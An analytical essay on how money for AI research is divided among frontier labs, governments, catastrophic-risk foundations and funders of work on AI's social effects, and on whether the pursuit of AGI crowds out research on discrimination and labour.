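The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion paid for computing for research and development, $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Research and development therefore took about 60 percent of the computing budget. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five divided their computing as Anthropic did, their research and development would account for less than 30 percent of the world's AI computing power. This figure is rough because the Anthropic numbers come from press reports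 and other developers may divide their computing differently.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tanna (2026) in *OpenAI spending hit $34 billion last year ahead of planned IPO*. The research figure is closer to a research budget than any capital spending figure, but it still doesn't measure spending on AGI research. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use research computing to test ideas, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Some of that work makes existing products cheaper or better.

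Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These figures don't show how much was for research, let alone for research on wages or discrimination.

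### Governments

Public money for AI is much scarcer than private money. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants related to AI between 2013 and 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same 12 years, including $1.6 billion from Britain. Like the private totals, these are not research budgets, since a contract may buy software for a government office.

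A federal progress report from 2024 gives a narrower figure: the government was requesting $3.1 billion for AI research, with $1.9 billion for projects mainly about AI and $1.2 billion for projects in which AI was secondary (ExecutiveGov, 2024). NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, explains that this count covers only nondefence work. Neither category separates out research on AI's social effects. A study of whether hospital software treats Black patients fairly might count as AI research, as health research with some AI in it, or as neither.

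China's totals are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI estimates that government-backed investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but nobody has published how much of that paid for research.

### Foundations concerned with catastrophic risk

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most detailed list of philanthropic funders in AI safety. Manifund runs a grant-making platform and is on the list itself. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses based on public information.

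| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025, in millions of dollars | Expected in 2026, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | 100 |
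| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Eight others | Various | 62 | 238 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

The apparent tripling is probably exaggerated. Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Longview has taken down the page announcing its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another. But other money is missing, such as a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient Giving announced in July but left out of its public database. Funding has clearly grown very fast, though nobody knows the exact amount.

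Some of this money pays for training courses, events, campaigns and salaries for people changing careers rather than for research. Some also goes to work that isn't about catastrophe in the narrow sense. A German fund on the list, which the investor Jan Beckers backed with €50 million in September, supports work on the concentration of power and on AI's gradual effects on human development. In June, fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might transform.

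### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is the largest recent commitment to work on AI's social effects. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities for the initiative: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each foundation has agreed to fund at least one. Part of the money goes into a shared fund, and the foundations distribute the rest themselves.

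In May 2026 the initiative announced more than $18 million in grants from the shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that only $8 million of this went to 12 named organisations. Ten received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme that will hold discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which ran from September to 21 October.

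MacArthur separately announced $10 million of its own grants for the initiative, including $2 million for the Brookings Institution to study how AI is reshaping society and $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to work on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers. Together with the shared fund's $18 million, these grants account for $28 million of the promised $500 million. The other foundations may have made more grants, some of which might have happened without Humanity AI. The whole $500 million shouldn't be counted as extra money for research, especially since the early grants also support journalism, advocacy and art.

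Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $740 billion a year on buildings and equipment, or about $100 million every 71 minutes. This comparison is a poor measure of neglect because most of what the companies are buying is not research. OpenAI's research and development budget, about 190 times Humanity AI's yearly average, is a fairer comparison. But that budget covers everything from chips to salaries, while Humanity AI is one group of grants and only part of the money for work on AI's social effects. The total would also include university salaries, government grants and the pay of most labour economists who study AI.

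### How priorities turn into projects

A funder can change what a laboratory studies, for example by deciding which applications are suitable, without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose a sociologist at an American charity wants to study a welfare agency's fraud-detection software. Humanity AI (2026) limited its open call to community-led projects on education, work and the economy, or culture, and gave priority to open models where a project depended on AI. To qualify, the sociologist would have to let claimants help set the agenda and perhaps present the study as one about the economy. Project Tailwind, a Coefficient Giving programme for new organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. To have a chance there, the sociologist might propose studying how governments lose control of automated systems. Either project could be good, but it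 would differ somewhat from the study the sociologist originally wanted to do.

Fellowships and small grants can change careers. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November, almost all in 2026, at an average of about $7,200. It also offers up to $200,000 to people who move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides on those applications in 12 days on average. A graduate who needs income in September may choose AI safety partly because a grant for studying discrimination would not arrive until spring.

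New institutes have longer-lasting effects because they hire people who later supervise students, review papers and advise governments. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is 20 times the amount Humanity AI awarded to its first 12 organisations. Foundations concerned with social effects also fund new programmes, but on a smaller scale. For example, the research institute Data & Society launched AI Civics with $2 million from Humanity AI (Data & Society, 2026).

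In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how such efforts helped create AI safety as a field. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, a community rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, used these to recruit people and produce knowledge at the same time. Its members then took its ideas into companies, universities and government.

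Prizes can draw researchers' attention to AGI even when the funder welcomes disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Entrants could win by arguing that the danger was small, but even the sceptics had to spend time on AGI that they could have spent on other problems, such as software that underpays warehouse workers.

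People in AI safety reasonably reply that most new fields begin with a few committed funders and a close community, and that researchers on AI's social harms also have their own conferences, fellowships and foundations. They add that who pays for an argument doesn't determine whether it is right. The field has also changed since 2024. It now produces over a thousand conference papers a year, mostly about how current models work, and reviewers from outside the original community assess many of them.

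Grant decisions are still fairly closed, though. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund created an advisory panel to give non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The fund has named four of the nine members, and at least three are AI safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI and FAR AI. They know the subject well, but they are unlikely to ask whether the money would do more good in labour economics.

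Funding is similarly concentrated on the other side. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center all received money from both Humanity AI and MacArthur's separate grants. *Who Controls AI?*, by Siegel Family Endowment, a founding partner of Humanity AI, describes the recipients as "actively shifting the balance of power". Researchers who suspect that large AI companies are good for consumers might be less likely to apply. Both groups of foundations influence which questions people ask, but the catastrophic-risk funders have far more money.

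### Does AI spending leave less for other work?

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic's warning that borrowing by technology companies could make capital more expensive for other businesses. That would probably hurt manufacturers long before it affected studies of discrimination, because such studies rarely depend on bank loans.

Competition inside the companies is more plausible. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so a manager there who wants more computing power may have to cut another project. But a shortage of cash is a weak reason for neglecting social research. One ten-thousandth of $740 billion is $74 million, enough to pay for many studies of chatbots and mental health. If the companies don't pay for them, the reason is more likely legal risk or a lack of interest.

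The two groups of foundations mostly have different donors. None of Humanity AI's ten founding partners is on Manifund's list of 13 AI safety funders. Ford's $16 billion endowment is separate from Moskovitz's fortune, so a larger grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't leave Ford with less. Ford could also afford to give much more. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investments each year. For Ford, that is about $800 million, eight times Humanity AI's yearly average for all ten foundations together. How much these foundations spend on AI depends mainly on how important their boards think it is compared with poverty, education or the arts.

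Their donors could still influence one another. A newly rich engineer who hears mainly about extinction might give to Longview instead of a charity that helps gig workers. Manifund's totals imply that catastrophic-risk funding will grow by about $1.29 billion in 2026. If 4 percent of that growth came from donors who would otherwise have funded work on AI's social effects, that work would lose about $51 million, half of Humanity AI's average annual funding. The 4 percent is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows whether catastrophic-risk funding reduces funding for work on social effects, increases it or has no effect.

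Each group has announced more money as the other has grown, so neither shows an obvious cut, but the figures are too vague to rule out a smaller loss. In November 2023, ten foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. Humanity AI later promised $500 million, but the pledges have no common timetable, so it is impossible to say how much yearly funding rose.

The division between the groups is also becoming less clear. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a programme on AI's economic effects, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local charities. The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. This is a form of crowding in, because the pursuit of AGI created the fortune that pays for the grants. But most of the money helps people use AI, and a charity that receives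 it may be less eager to study the harm OpenAI's products do.

### Federal cuts

The American government made the clearest recent cuts to research on social effects. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, began ending grants it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion or with the study of misinformation, and within weeks it had ended more than a thousand. Researchers who study discrimination and deception by AI work on closely related subjects.

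Politics explains these cuts much better than the goal of AGI does. President Trump campaigned against diversity programmes and ordered agencies to end them on his first day back in office. His administration also wanted to shrink NSF as a whole. It asked for $3.9 billion for 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The administration then asked for about $4 billion for 2027. A cut that deep would also hurt mathematics, physics and basic research on AI.

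But the government was also giving AI priority within a shrinking budget. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut nondefence research and development by 10 percent while providing $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. According to Scientific American, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee that overall research funding would fall in 2027 but that the government would spend $5 billion on promoting AI in science. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other research. Using AI in science is not the same as pursuing AGI, though, and a biologist without AI expertise has as much reason to worry about losing funding as someone who studies biased algorithms.

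Comparing grants could distinguish between the two explanations. If NSF ended studies of racial discrimination in housing as often as studies of racial discrimination by AI, the government's attitude to discrimination would be the likely cause. If it ended mainly the AI studies and gave the money to projects on more powerful models, the pursuit of AGI would be a much more likely cause.

### What grant records could show

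Existing lists of grants are weak evidence on whether the pursuit of human-level AI crowds out other AI research. Coefficient Giving sometimes moves grants between years or categories, and the listed 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks. A fund can also shrink because donors have moved their money elsewhere, even while funding for its cause grows. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, while catastrophic-risk funding as a whole was growing.

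A better database would list each grant's donor, recipient, subject, amount and decision date, and whether the money was for research. It would also list rejected applications, so that researchers could compare people who narrowly won an AI safety grant with people who narrowly missed one, and see how many of those who missed out studied discrimination or jobs instead. BlueDot could provide simpler evidence by publishing what the recipients of its 1,276 grants did before. If hardly any had worked on AI ethics, the grants would be taking few people from that field, although they might still attract students who would have entered it.

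Sudden changes in funding would also help test for crowding out. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, catastrophic-risk organisations lost a major donor for reasons unrelated to AI. If the FTX Future Fund had been drawing people away from work on social harms, some of them should then have returned to it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and interest in every kind of AI research soared, which could obscure any such shift. Researchers could get around this problem by comparing organisations that had relied on FTX money with similar ones that had not, and tracking where their staff went next.
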